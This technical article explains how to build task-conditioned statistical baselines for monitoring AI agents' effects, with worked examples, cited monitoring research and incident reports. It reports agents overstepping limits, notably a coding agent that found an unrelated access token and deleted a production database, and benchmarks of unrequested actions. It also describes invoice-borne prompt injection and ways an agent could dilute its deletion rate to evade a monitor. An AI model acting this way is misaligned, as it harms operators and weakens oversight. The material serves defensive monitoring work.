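# Task-conditioned baselines for the effects of AI agents

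## Why does an effect baseline have to depend on the task?

A task-conditioned baseline is a statistical description of what an AI agent normally changes in the world when it works on a particular kind of task. Monitoring software compares the agent's changes in each new piece of work with that description and raises an alert when the difference is large. The baseline has to depend on the task because one agent may answer a customer's question, rewrite part of a company's code and pay a supplier within the same minute. An amount of change that is routine in one of these tasks would be alarming in another.

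An AI agent is a system in which a large language model can act as well as write. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts: the model, a system prompt defining the agent's role, a set of tools that connect to outside services, and ordinary code that passes messages between the model and the tools. Some tools only fetch data. Others, which the paper calls action tools, do things whose results someone outside the system can observe, such as sending or deleting emails.

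An effect is any change or access that the agent causes outside its own text output, such as a file edit, a network transfer, a payment or a deletion. Opening a confidential record counts as an effect even if the record doesn't change, so effects include slightly more than what action tools do. A run is one execution of the agent on one request, ending with its last action. The effect record of a run lists its measured effects. For a simple payment, it might list 0 files changed, 1 transfer and 0 records deleted.

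The effect baseline is the distribution of effects expected from legitimate runs. To judge a new run, the monitor computes a tail probability, which is the chance, under the baseline, of an effect at least as extreme as the one observed. The monitor flags the run if this probability is below a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of runs with an illegitimate effect that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the monitor can only reduce both at once by using a better baseline.

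### One distribution or several

E stands for the effect record. The simplest baseline is the pooled baseline, P(E), a single distribution for all runs whatever their task. The conditioned baseline is P(E | task, user, tools, environment), the distribution of E given those four conditioning variables. The task is the type of request, such as refactoring code (restructuring a program without changing what it does) or paying a supplier. The environment might be a test system or the live one, and deleting a database means something quite different in each. Runs with the same values of all four variables form a stratum and share a baseline.

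The two baselines are linked by a simple identity. If s stands for a stratum, then

P(E) = Σₛ P(s) · P(E | s)

so the pooled baseline is an average of the conditioned ones, weighted by how much traffic each stratum has. The trouble with it is that the average may describe no actual kind of run.

The following deployment is invented, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. A company's agent carries out 10,000 legitimate runs a month. Of these, 7,000 are replies to support questions, which almost never change a file. Another 2,000 are refactorings, with a median of 30 files changed and a 99th percentile of 400. The remaining 1,000 are supplier payments, each of which changes no files and makes one transfer. The company can review 1% of runs.

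| Task type | Runs a month | Files changed | Alerts, one pooled 1% threshold | Alerts, separate 1% thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support reply | 7,000 | almost always 0 | 0 | at most 70 |
| Refactoring | 2,000 | median 30, 99th percentile 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Supplier payment | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | at most 10 |
| All | 10,000 | | 100 | at most 100 |

A pooled threshold on the number of files changed gives all 100 alerts to refactorings, because the 100 runs that changed the most files are all refactorings. The false alarm rate is 1% overall, but 5% for refactorings and zero for everything else. If the file counts of refactorings follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of the count) that fits the two figures given, the threshold is about 190 files.

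Suppose a payment run edits 50 files, perhaps because an invoice contained hidden instructions or because the agent misread the request. Someone should review the run in either case, but the pooled monitor passes it because 50 is well below the threshold of 190. On the same log-normal curve, about 32% of refactorings change 50 files or more, so the pooled tail probability is roughly 0.2 × 0.32, or 0.065, which is about one run in fifteen. Among payments, the tail probability is too small to distinguish from zero with a thousand runs, so a monitor with a separate threshold for each task would flag the run.

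It does so without extra alerts. One per cent of each stratum comes to 70, 20 and 10 alerts. The first and last figures are upper limits that the monitor may never reach, because where nearly every run changes no files, a rule that flags any file change may produce only a handful of alerts.

The same thing happens with other effects. One run in ten makes a transfer, so a transfer is not unusual under the pooled baseline, and a 1% threshold on the number of transfers would not flag a refactoring run that pays somebody.

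Conditioning on the task raises the threshold for refactorings from about 190 files to 400, so 80 runs that the pooled monitor would have sent to a reviewer now pass. If one of them concealed sabotage, the pooled monitor would have done better. The argument for accepting this risk is that the number of alerts is limited, and they should go where the evidence is strong. Changing 300 files is weak evidence of a problem in a refactoring, while changing 50 is strong evidence of one in a payment.

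A hand-written rule that payment runs may not edit files would catch the same run without statistics. But that rule also depends on the task, so the only open question is whether people write the expectations down or software learns them.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than AI agents. According to *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), early work on anomalies in context mostly dealt with time series or maps, and used either time or place as the context. Song, Wu and colleagues introduced the general method in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (2007). Because people stop using software that reports too many unremarkable data points as anomalies, they let the user divide the attributes of the data into two groups. Environmental attributes are those whose values the user would never treat as a sign of trouble in themselves, but which change the expected distribution of the remaining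 attributes, whose values can reveal an anomaly. The paper's abstract calls the remaining attributes result attributes, but they are more commonly called indicator attributes.

For an agent, the environmental attributes are the task type, user, tools and environment, and the indicators are its effects. Neither a payment run nor a change to 50 files somewhere in the company is alarming on its own, but a payment run that changes 50 files is.

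Catterson, McArthur and Moss (2010), in *On-Line Conditional Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Data for Transformer Monitoring*, applied the method to two ageing electrical transformers at a British substation. An oil temperature that is normal on a hot day under heavy load is an anomaly on a cold day under light load. A fixed limit high enough to allow the summer temperature would therefore miss the winter fault.

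The model has three parts. The first, U, is a set of overlapping bell curves fitted to the environmental data, so that each curve Uᵢ stands for a typical set of conditions. The second, V, does the same for the indicators. The third is a table of probabilities P(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) that links them: given conditions of type i, how often do the indicators come from cluster j? For a new observation with environment x and indicators y, the density is

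p(y | x) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | x) · Σⱼ P(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) · p(y | Vⱼ)

In the invented deployment, V would contain a cluster for "dozens of files, no transfer", and 50 files would fit it well. That cluster has almost no weight in the table when the task is a payment, so the density is near zero.

The task works better as a condition on the baseline than as one more column in the effect record given to an ordinary anomaly detector. *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016) describes the extra-column method as a conventional approach, but cites evidence that detection is more precise when contextual attributes (here, the task) are kept separate from behavioral ones (here, the effects). A detector that works on the joint distribution scores P(E, task), which equals P(task) · P(E | task), so a rare task lowers the score however well the agent behaves. The conditioned baseline avoids this by leaving out the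 factor P(task). If customers of the invented company ask for a tax export ten times a month, every such run has a joint probability of about 0.001 at most, and a detector that flags low joint probabilities would flag all ten.

Sometimes the conditions themselves are new. Catterson and colleagues consider a heatwave unlike anything in the training data. They conclude that the model has no basis for a judgement, so it should call the reading neither normal nor abnormal and raise no alert. Similarly, in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2011) deliberately give low anomaly scores to cases far from all earlier ones.

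This seems reasonable for weather, but it is a worse default for an agent, because a new kind of request may be exactly the one a person should see. A monitor can still report that no baseline exists for such a run, but send the run to a reviewer instead of passing it. The assumption that environmental attributes do not themselves indicate an anomaly is also safer for air temperature than for anything an agent can influence.

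### Usual is not the same as authorised

A baseline that software learns from past runs describes which effects are usual. An effect is authorised when the user's request and the operator's rules permit it, even if it is unusual, and a usual effect can still be unauthorised.

Suppose an engineer at the invented company asks the agent to rename a module that 900 files refer to. The run far exceeds the 400-file threshold but is entirely legitimate. *AgentSentry* (2026), which concerns a different system from the similarly named Agent-Sentry, gives general reasons to expect such cases. Legitimate multi-step work contains uncommon branches, optional tool calls and planning choices that vary with the model, all of which are hard for an anomaly detector to distinguish from malicious deviations. Finer strata would help with some of these cases, but there will always be legitimate requests without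 precedent.

In the opposite case, an attacker plants a false account number in an invoice and the agent pays it. The effect record shows no files and one transfer, like a thousand others that month. Recording the recipient as well would expose the unfamiliar account, but not an unrequested second payment to a familiar supplier. In the comparison in *AgentSentry*, existing defences that check the trace of a run had this weakness. They suppressed obvious deviations but remained vulnerable to attacks that followed a plausible path. Tracing where each piece of data came from is not enough either, because harmless and malicious content can arrive through the same authorised tool.

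A baseline could absorb bad habits even without an attacker. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports on a benchmark that measures how often coding agents take harmless but unrequested actions. When the prompt no longer stated the authorised scope, the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. All of these actions were within the agent's permissions. The scenarios were purpose-built, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary offices. Still, at that rate, if only a tenth of the actions took the same form, such as deleting old log files, that deletion would occur in 1.7% of runs, and a baseline with a 1% threshold would treat it as normal.

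Designers of monitors have responded by adding information about what the user or operator wanted. Sequeira and colleagues learn a bound on the agent's behaviour from past legitimate runs and check sensitive values against a list of known ones. For the remaining cases, where past runs cannot distinguish a legitimate new request from a careful attack, they still need a language model to compare the proposed action with the user's request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives the monitor an explicit profile of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits, so the monitor does not have to infer whether an action is permitted from how often it occurs. An alert from a purely statistical baseline is best treated as a reason to examine the run, and the absence of an alert as fairly weak evidence that the run was proper.

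### How much direct research exists

Very little research addresses this use of baselines directly. Rashidi's July 2026 review sorts 39 papers on the execution security of coding agents into 17 categories. Only one paper, *Agent-Sentry* by Sequeira and colleagues, is in the category he summarises as comparing an action trace with a baseline and flagging the deviation. The count probably understates the field somewhat, since he assigns each paper to a single category by its main mechanism and covers only security at the point of execution. He also describes the category as judging actions after the fact, which is slightly inaccurate because *Agent-Sentry* intercepts each proposed action before it runs.

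A wider search adds little. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It places nine under the detection of anomalies in execution, and cites two of those for learning what counts as anomalous from the signals of earlier runs. Those two try to detect failed executions and hidden backdoors in an agent's behaviour, which overlaps with detecting unauthorised effects but is not the same problem. The review recognises that some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to the intent of the task, but the monitors it describes under that heading mostly rely on a language model's judgement rather than estimating a distribution for each kind of task. Much of the evidence on conditioned baselines therefore has to come from older fields, where the indicators were oil temperatures or doctors' decisions and no one had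 a motive to falsify the context.

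## How are an agent's effects measured and given a distribution?

An agent's effects occur in files, network connections and other companies' systems, and no single instrument records all of them, whereas one thermometer is enough to measure an oil temperature. Any effects that go unrecorded will be missing from the baseline.

### Where a monitor can observe effects

| Place of observation | What it records | What it misses |
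| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-call log | Name and arguments of each tool the agent calls, including built-in file tools | What a script does once the agent has started it |
| Shell wrapper | Commands such as rm, git and curl, with their arguments | Built-in tools that bypass the shell, and file operations inside a program |
| System-call trace | Each request a traced program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file | The purpose of the access, and work done by processes outside the trace, such as a database server |
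| Snapshots before and after the run | Every file whose content differs, whatever changed it | Reads, files that the agent created and deleted within the run, and anything outside the copied directories |
| Network proxy | Destination, time and volume of each connection | The content of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy can decrypt it, and connections that avoid the proxy |

Many coding agents have a built-in edit tool that doesn't go through the shell, so a shell wrapper alone may record no changes while the agent rewrites a whole directory. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a shell wrapper with the agent's own event stream and snapshots of the file system. System calls show what a script actually does, but they can be hard to interpret. For example, a search for one word may open every file on the machine. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and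 colleagues, 2026) attributes 17 of its monitor's 74 false alarms to such commands reading sensitive files.

For payments and databases, the service that carries out the agent's request often has the best record of the effect. A tool-call log shows that the agent requested a transfer, but checking whether the money moved requires the bank's ledger. Likewise, one database command can delete a million rows, and only the database has a record of how many were deleted.

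When a monitor uses several channels, a single edit may appear in the tool log, the system-call trace and the snapshot, and the monitor should count it once. It should also record "no change" separately from "not observed". Suppose an update at the invented company moves the agent's edits from shell commands to a built-in tool. A shell-only count for refactorings would drop from a median of 30 files to zero, although the agent was changing as many files as before. The old baseline would raise no alarm, because only high counts trigger one, and a new baseline learned from these zeros would be useless.

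### One scale for unlike effects

Files, bytes and dollars have no common unit, but their tail probabilities do. Let E now stand for one measured effect rather than the whole effect record, e for its value in the new run, and c for the run's conditions, meaning the values of its conditioning variables. The tail probability is

u = P(E ≥ e | c)

Suppose a refactoring run changes 300 files and sends out 2 gigabytes. On the log-normal curve used earlier for refactorings, 300 files gives u ≈ 0.02. If one refactoring in 500 sends 2 gigabytes or more, the transfer has u = 0.002, so it is more unusual than the file count. If the baseline is correct, at most 1% of legitimate runs have u below 0.01 on any given effect, so a 1% threshold means the same for files as for bytes. For counts, the share is often less than 1% because u can take only certain values. Checking several effects at once produces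 more false alarms than checking one, and combining their values of u requires assumptions about how the effects depend on each other.

The simplest estimate needs no curve at all. If k of the n past runs in the stratum had an effect at least as large as e, then

u = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The added ones count the new run as a member of its own comparison group, so u is never zero. With 50 past runs, u cannot go below 1/51, or about 2%, so a 1% threshold would never flag anything. The most extreme value on record can reach 1% only with at least 99 past runs. Getting a smaller u from the same data requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and the right shape depends on the kind of effect.

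For any kind of effect, a low value can be suspicious. If a backup run copies nothing, for example, the relevant probability is the lower tail, P(E ≤ e | c), instead of the upper tail.

### Counts with many zeros

The Poisson distribution, the textbook model for counts, requires the variance to equal the mean, but agents' counts vary far more than that. On the same log-normal curve, the company's refactorings change about 56 files on average with a standard deviation of about 87, while a Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 7.5. The negative binomial distribution adds a parameter r for the extra spread. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean, and r would be about 0.4 for these refactorings.

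Deletions usually call for something else, because most runs delete nothing. A hurdle model treats the count in two stages. It estimates the probability π that a run deletes anything at all, and then fits a separate distribution to the runs that do. For any e of 1 or more,

u = π · P(E ≥ e | E ≥ 1, c)

Suppose 6% of refactorings delete files. These delete eight files on average, and a tenth of them delete 20 or more. A run that deletes 20 files has u = 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. The overall mean is 0.48 deletions per run, and a Poisson distribution with that mean would give 20 or more deletions a probability of about one in 10²⁵. It would also give four or more deletions a probability below 1%, so the monitor would flag a large share of the 6% of runs in which deleting files is normal.

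A negative binomial with a small r can also produce many zeros. The hurdle model is better when the reasons for doing something at all differ from the reasons for doing a lot of it. For example, whether a refactoring deletes any files may depend on whether the user asked to remove dead code, while the number deleted may depend on how much dead code there is.

### Heavy-tailed amounts

Bytes and money have heavy tails, meaning a few legitimate values are many times larger than the typical one. Suppose the company's supplier payments have a median of $2,000 and a 99th percentile of $60,000, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean is then about $5,800 and the standard deviation about $15,900. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean, which here is anything above about $53,600. About 1.2% of payments exceed that limit, roughly nine times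 the 0.13% that would exceed it if the amounts themselves followed a bell curve. Fitting the curve to the logarithm of the amount removes the error, and a hurdle can handle runs that move no money.

Even on a log scale, the assumed distribution may fit poorly in the far tail, where one quarterly tax bill can exceed everything else. An operator can avoid assuming a distribution by reading upper quantiles directly from past runs, but these depend on only a few runs. With 1,000 payments, only ten lie at or above a 1% limit set this way, and the share of future payments above it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. A 0.1% limit depends on the largest payment alone. As a compromise, the analyst can use extreme-value statistics to fit a curve only to the values above some high level and extrapolate from there.

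### Resources seen before or new

Hosts, file paths and payment recipients have no natural order, so "at least as extreme" usually means "at least as rare" for them. For a host the agent has contacted before, u is the combined share of contacts that go to hosts no more common than that one. For a new host, u is the probability that a contact goes to any host not yet on record.

That probability may seem impossible to estimate, since it concerns things nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, infers it from the things seen exactly once:

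P(next resource is new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of recorded contacts and N₁ the number of resources with exactly one contact. If a stratum has 300 recorded contacts and 24 of them went to hosts seen once, the estimate is 24/300, or 8%. To see why, take away each of the 300 contacts in turn and check whether its host appears among the other 299. It fails to appear 24 times, so 24 of the 300 contacts would have looked new against the rest.

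In this stratum, a new host alone is therefore a weak signal. A run that makes ten independent contacts has a 57% chance of including one, because 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57. Among payments, where only one contact in 1,000 might involve a new host, the same event warrants an alert.

But contacts within a run are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 contacts came from 60 runs with five contacts each. Independence would imply a new host in 34% of runs. But if all 24 one-off hosts came from five research runs, and every other host appeared in several runs, then only five of the 60 runs, or 8%, contained a host that no other run had contacted. A monitor that scores whole runs should therefore estimate this rate by leaving out one whole run at a time.

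The result also depends on how the monitor names the resources an agent affects. Temporary files with random names and the machine-generated subdomains of some cloud services always count as new, so the operator can group them by directory or by owner. But if a group is too broad, an attacker's account on a popular cloud service would count as familiar.

### Rare irreversible acts

Some acts, such as dropping a production database, may never occur in the recorded legitimate runs, even though their true rate could be above zero. If n independent runs contain no such act, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n.

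For 1,000 payment runs without a deletion, the bound is 0.3%. For a stratum of 20 such runs it is 14%, so the absence of deletions there is very weak evidence. Bringing the bound below 1% requires 299 runs without a deletion. The rank formula above needed only 99 because it limits false alarms on average over many possible histories, whereas the bound applies to the operator's one actual history.

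An alert sent after a database has been deleted is of limited use, so an operator may reasonably require approval for such acts however often they occur. The operator can still use the statistics to estimate how often that rule would interrupt legitimate work. The definition of the act also matters, because a log that records only "git push" combines pushing code to a side branch, which is routine and easy to reverse, with overwriting the history of the main branch, which may not be.

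### Conditional quantiles and quantile regression forests

A separate distribution for each stratum works when the conditions are a few categories, but less well when a condition is numerical. In the earlier example of a module that 900 files refer to, the monitor could count those references before the run begins. Hardly any past run will have exactly 900 references, but the expected number of changed files should rise with the number of references.

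The conditional quantile Q₀.₉₉(c) is the value that 99% of legitimate runs under conditions c do not exceed. For example, it might be 60 files when 40 files refer to the module, and 1,100 when 900 do. An ordinary regression predicts only the average for each c, which is little help in deciding how far above average is too far.

A quantile regression forest, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, estimates the whole conditional distribution. It consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits a random sample of past runs by their conditions into small groups called leaves. To judge a new run, the software finds its leaf in each tree and gives the past runs there equal weights that add up to 1. It then averages each past run's weights over all trees. In a forest of two trees, if a past run is one of four in the new run's leaf in the first tree and one of five in the second, its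 weight is (1/4 + 1/5)/2, or 0.225. The tail probability is the total weight of past runs whose effect was at least e.

*Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2023) introduces QCAD, a detector built on this method. For each case, QCAD selects up to 500 cases with the most similar context and grows a forest on them for each behavioural feature (for an agent, each effect). It then divides the predicted distribution into 100 intervals of equal probability and scores a value by the width of the interval it falls in, rather than by computing u. A wide interval means that few similar cases have values nearby. This score can detect an odd value in the middle of a distribution that a tail probability would miss, such as 12 changed files when similar runs change either none or about 30. Values outside the predicted range score higher, but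 QCAD caps each feature's score before averaging so that one extreme feature cannot dominate. The cap seems wrong for agents, because one enormous deletion should be enough to produce a high overall score.

Li and van Leeuwen compared QCAD with eight other detectors on 10 synthetic datasets and 20 real ones, which covered subjects such as concrete and liver patients but not agents. To create anomalies, they picked cases at random and moved each behavioural feature up or down by 10% to 50% of its range. Their main measures included the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every anomaly ranks above every normal case. QCAD did best by this measure on nine of the synthetic datasets, and its average rank on the real ones was 1.40, against 3.30 for the runner-up. However, Li's 2025 thesis, *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, which reprints the study, reports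 no significant difference on this measure between QCAD and two older contextual methods, one from Song and colleagues and one from *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection*.

QCAD did less well in a later test by Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, which used five of the real datasets with one behavioural feature in each. Their own method beat QCAD on four. Even a simple Z-score beat QCAD on three by the precision-recall measure. The Z-score is the distance from a linear prediction, divided by a single standard deviation for the whole dataset. On the abalone data QCAD scored 0.28, compared with 0.96 in the original study. Part of the difference probably comes from the task, since the original anomalies had five altered features and these had one.

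The Z-score's success may not carry over to agents. The method assumes the same spread in every context, which suits shifts of similar size everywhere, but a single standard deviation for payments and refactorings together would be far too wide for the payments. Still, the Z-score takes little compute, and a forest is worth using only if it performs better on an operator's own runs.

Bindini and colleagues also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single score does not distinguish. Effects may vary widely under the given conditions, or there may be too few runs under those conditions to tell. Their method models both the expected value and the spread as smooth functions of the context, and reports an interval around each score that widens where data are scarce. When they set aside the 5% of cases with the widest intervals, the precision-recall measure on the fish-toxicity data rose from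 0.67 to 0.74. QCAD has no comparable safeguard, because it uses each case's nearest neighbours however distant they are.

### Whether to adjust for run length

Longer runs tend to have more effects, so it is tempting to divide each count by the number of steps. A more flexible version includes length in the model for the mean:

log μ = a + b · log(length)

The expected count is proportional to length when b = 1 and does not depend on length when b = 0. Past runs determine the value of b, which can fall between 0 and 1 or outside that range.

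The adjustment makes sense in football, where a player's minutes depend largely on his coach. Li and van Leeuwen applied QCAD to 532 English Premier League players, with goals and assists as the behavioural features and minutes played among the contextual ones. QCAD gave a high anomaly score to Matheus Pereira, who scored 11 goals, but classed Patrick Bamford, who scored 17, as normal, because it compared each with players of similar position, age and playing time.

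Dividing the number of deletions by the length of a run can be misleading, because the damage depends on the total and the agent largely determines the length. A run that deletes 1,000 records one at a time is long because of the deletions, so dividing by length would make it look like a run that deletes ten. The agent could also lower its rate of deletions by reading harmless files between them.

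It is safer to adjust for the amount of work requested, measured before the agent starts, such as the number of invoices attached or the number of files that refer to a module. The monitor can then treat run length as an effect with its own baseline, so that a payment run of 2,000 steps attracts attention even if it changes nothing. Where the user controls the length, as in a session with twenty separate requests, it is reasonable to divide the count of routine edits by the number of requests. For irreversible acts, the monitor should use the undivided total.

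## Which variables should a baseline be conditioned on?

A monitor could condition a baseline on almost any information available before a run starts, even the day of the week. But each added variable splits the same past runs into smaller groups, so a variable should be kept only if it improves the baseline's predictions. Harmful effects must also still look unusual after the variable is added, and some variables that improve predictions make those effects look normal.

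### Testing a variable for usefulness and safety

To test whether a variable is useful, the operator fits one baseline with it and one without it, then compares them on legitimate runs held out from fitting. Held-out runs are necessary because adding even a random variable, such as a coin toss, tends to improve the fit to the data used for fitting.

One way to compare baselines is by their average log score. The log score is −log P(e | c), where P(e | c) is the probability that the baseline gave to the effect that occurred, so lower is better. Suppose the invented company also uses its agent for 1,000 database maintenance runs, 800 in staging (a test copy of the system) and 200 in production (the live system). One staging run in ten deletes a storage volume (a virtual disk that can hold a database), and no production run does. A baseline that ignores the environment gives deletion a probability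 of 8% and has an average log score of about 0.28, using natural logarithms. Adding the environment lowers the score only to about 0.26, because most runs delete nothing and both baselines predict that well. Yet the tail probability of a deletion in production falls from 8% to 1/201, or about 0.5%, which is low enough to trigger an alert at a 1% threshold. A small gain in the average score is therefore a poor reason to reject a variable.

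The quantile loss measures the quality of a limit instead of a whole distribution. If q is the baseline's estimate of the 99th percentile, the loss for a run with effect e is

0.99 · (e − q) if e is above q, and 0.01 · (q − e) otherwise

A run that exceeds the limit by 100 files has a loss of 99, while one that falls 100 files below it has a loss of 1. The true 99th percentile gives the lowest average loss. This measure suits a monitor because alerts depend on the limit, but a handful of very large runs can determine the result, so the comparison needs a lot of data.

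Neither measure tests safety. Suppose one sales employee has the agent export customer records in 25% of her runs, while her colleagues do so in 0.2% of theirs. Conditioning on the user improves the log score because her exports become predictable. It also raises the tail probability of an export from 0.2% to 25%, so the monitor will never flag one. If she is passing the records to a competitor, the baseline now includes the theft as normal behavior, and the usefulness test can't reveal this because the operator has wrongly counted her exports as legitimate.

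To test whether a variable is safe to include, the operator collects or constructs runs with the effects it wants to catch, and computes their tail probabilities with and without the variable. If adding the variable raises these probabilities above the alert threshold, the operator should leave it out for that effect but can still use it for others. For example, the user's identity might help predict how many files a run edits, while the baseline for exports uses only the user's role. The operator can also ask whether a reviewer would accept the variable's value as a reason for the effect. A reviewer may accept that a user exported invoices because she works in billing, but not because she has exported them every week.

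### Task, user, tools and model version

| Variable | Effects it helps to predict | Where a monitor can read its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task type | Nearly all of them, including files changed, payments and hosts contacted | The request, or the ticket or form that started the run |
| User or role | Which records and directories the run touches, and the size of payments | The login session and the staff directory |
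| Tool set | Which kinds of effect are possible, and through which channel | The agent's configuration and the permissions of its credentials |
| Environment | Deletions, restarts and changes to a database's structure | The hosting provider's inventory of resources |
| Model version | Number of steps, size of edits and unrequested actions | The model name in the log of calls to the model |

A baseline that ignores task type can miss the company's payment run that edits 50 files. A baseline that includes task type can still miss it if the label comes from what the agent did instead of what the user asked for. A classifier that reads the whole run might label it "payment with document changes", and 50 edited files would then be normal for its type. Even a label taken from the request can be wrong, since software usually has to infer it from ordinary language.

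If a baseline is not conditioned on the user or role, an accounts clerk and a finance director share one payment limit, which is likely to be too high for the clerk and too low for the director. But a person's own computer use does not reliably predict what an agent will do for them. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes that an agent may reach a system that the person who assigned the task does not use directly. A security team therefore also needs to record the task and whose permissions the agent used. The article cites a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, in which 76.2% of respondents kept baselines for user sign-ins and roughly half kept them for AI agents. The variables for a baseline can also be hard to record. One security chief described agent activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team may see the network traffic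 but be unable to tell which agent produced it. Attaching a run identifier to each effect when it happens would let the team trace the effect to its agent.

The tool set matters because an agent without a payment tool normally makes no payments. If half the runs of a task have the tool and 10% of those make a payment, a baseline that ignores tools gives a rate of 5%, which is too low for runs with the tool and far too high for runs without it. The baseline should be conditioned on the tools the operator granted, not the tools the agent used. Otherwise, a run that used a forbidden tool would be compared only with other runs that used it, and the use would look normal.

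Model version is the hardest variable to decide on. An update that makes edits larger may cause a burst of false alarms if the monitor ignores the version, but conditioning on it leaves each new version with no past runs for comparison. Conditioning on the model can also hide behavior the monitor should catch. In the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code took at least one out-of-scope action in 27.7% of runs with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, compared with 11.8% with MiniMax-M2.7. A baseline conditioned on the model would predict these actions better, and could come to treat them as normal for Sonnet. The benchmark compares different models rather than versions of one, so an ordinary update may change much less. Still, it seems safer to keep the old limits on sensitive effects until someone has reviewed how the new version differs.

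### Environment and the PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met an obstacle. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. One call to Railway's API removed the database and the backups on the same volume. Qu and colleagues describe the work as a migration, but Crane, as quoted, mentions only a routine task.

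Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It had run into a credential mismatch and found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway later recovered the data.

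Deleting a volume can be routine in staging, where teams often discard and rebuild databases. In the invented maintenance runs, a volume deletion has a tail probability of about 10% in staging and 0.5% in production. A monitor that ignored the environment would have been unlikely to flag the PocketOS deletion.

But adding the environment would have helped only if the monitor had used the right value. The task was in staging, so a monitor that took the environment from the task would have compared the deletion with other staging deletions and let it pass. The command Abdelwahab reproduces contains a volume identifier but doesn't name an environment, so a monitor would have had to look up the volume in the provider's inventory to discover that it held production data. For deletions, the baseline should use the environment of the resource the action affects. If several environments share a resource,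 the monitor should apply the strictest of their limits.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be confined to staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the mistake is plausible, and a monitor that relied on the same staging label would repeat it. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly made a similar mistake when it took a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

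The case also shows why the tool set should contain only what the operator granted. When critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (quoted in Information Age). If the monitor's tool set had included everything the token could do, deleting volumes would have looked like an available function. Using the token was suspicious even before the agent deleted anything, because the token was not among the tools needed for the task.

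Even a correct alert would have had to come before the call to prevent the loss, because Railway's API carried out deletions immediately. The company's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended this delay to the API. An alert that arrives an hour after the call could now save the data.

### Combining variables

The simplest way to use several variables is to estimate a separate distribution for every combination of their values. With 20 task types and five tool sets, that already means 100 groups, many of them with few runs or none. An additive model instead gives each value its own contribution:

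log μ = a + b(task) + b(tools)

Here μ is the expected size of the effect, such as the number of files changed. The model needs 24 numbers: one for a starting combination, 19 for the other task types and four for the other tool sets. It needs less data because every run with a given tool set helps to estimate that tool set's contribution, whatever the task. It can also predict the effect size for a combination that has never occurred.

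The saving depends on the assumption that a tool changes the expected count by the same factor in every task, because adding on the logarithmic scale means multiplying on the original one. Suppose a bulk-editing tool raises the typical refactoring from 30 files to 90 but makes no difference to documentation updates, which change four files either way. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. With equal numbers of runs in the four groups, an additive model fitted to the logarithms would predict about 68 files for refactorings with the tool and 39 without it, and about five and three for documentation updates. The limit would therefore be too low for refactorings with the tool and too high for those without it.

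Real agents also show interactions. Qu and colleagues found that the odds of an out-of-scope action in Claude Code were about 2.6 times as high with Sonnet 4.6 as with GLM-4.6, but only about 0.37 times as high in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. An additive model of the log-odds would have to use one ratio for both products, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

An operator can deal with this by starting from the additive model and adding a term only for pairs of values that seem to interact, such as refactoring with the bulk-editing tool. Each such term adds one number to the model instead of 76. It should pass the same two tests as a new variable, since a term for one user and one kind of export could hide a theft as easily as a separate baseline for that user.

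### A user's own history or a peer group

The sales employee's exports look normal compared with her own past runs but unusual compared with her colleagues'. Fraud researchers have long faced the same choice. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002), a review of the field, explains that expected behaviour can be based on an account's own past or on similar accounts. An account's own past can reveal unusual behaviour that a group comparison would hide. For example, some customers use one card only for petrol and another only for the supermarket, so a grocery purchase on the petrol card is suspicious, though it would be ordinary on most people's cards.

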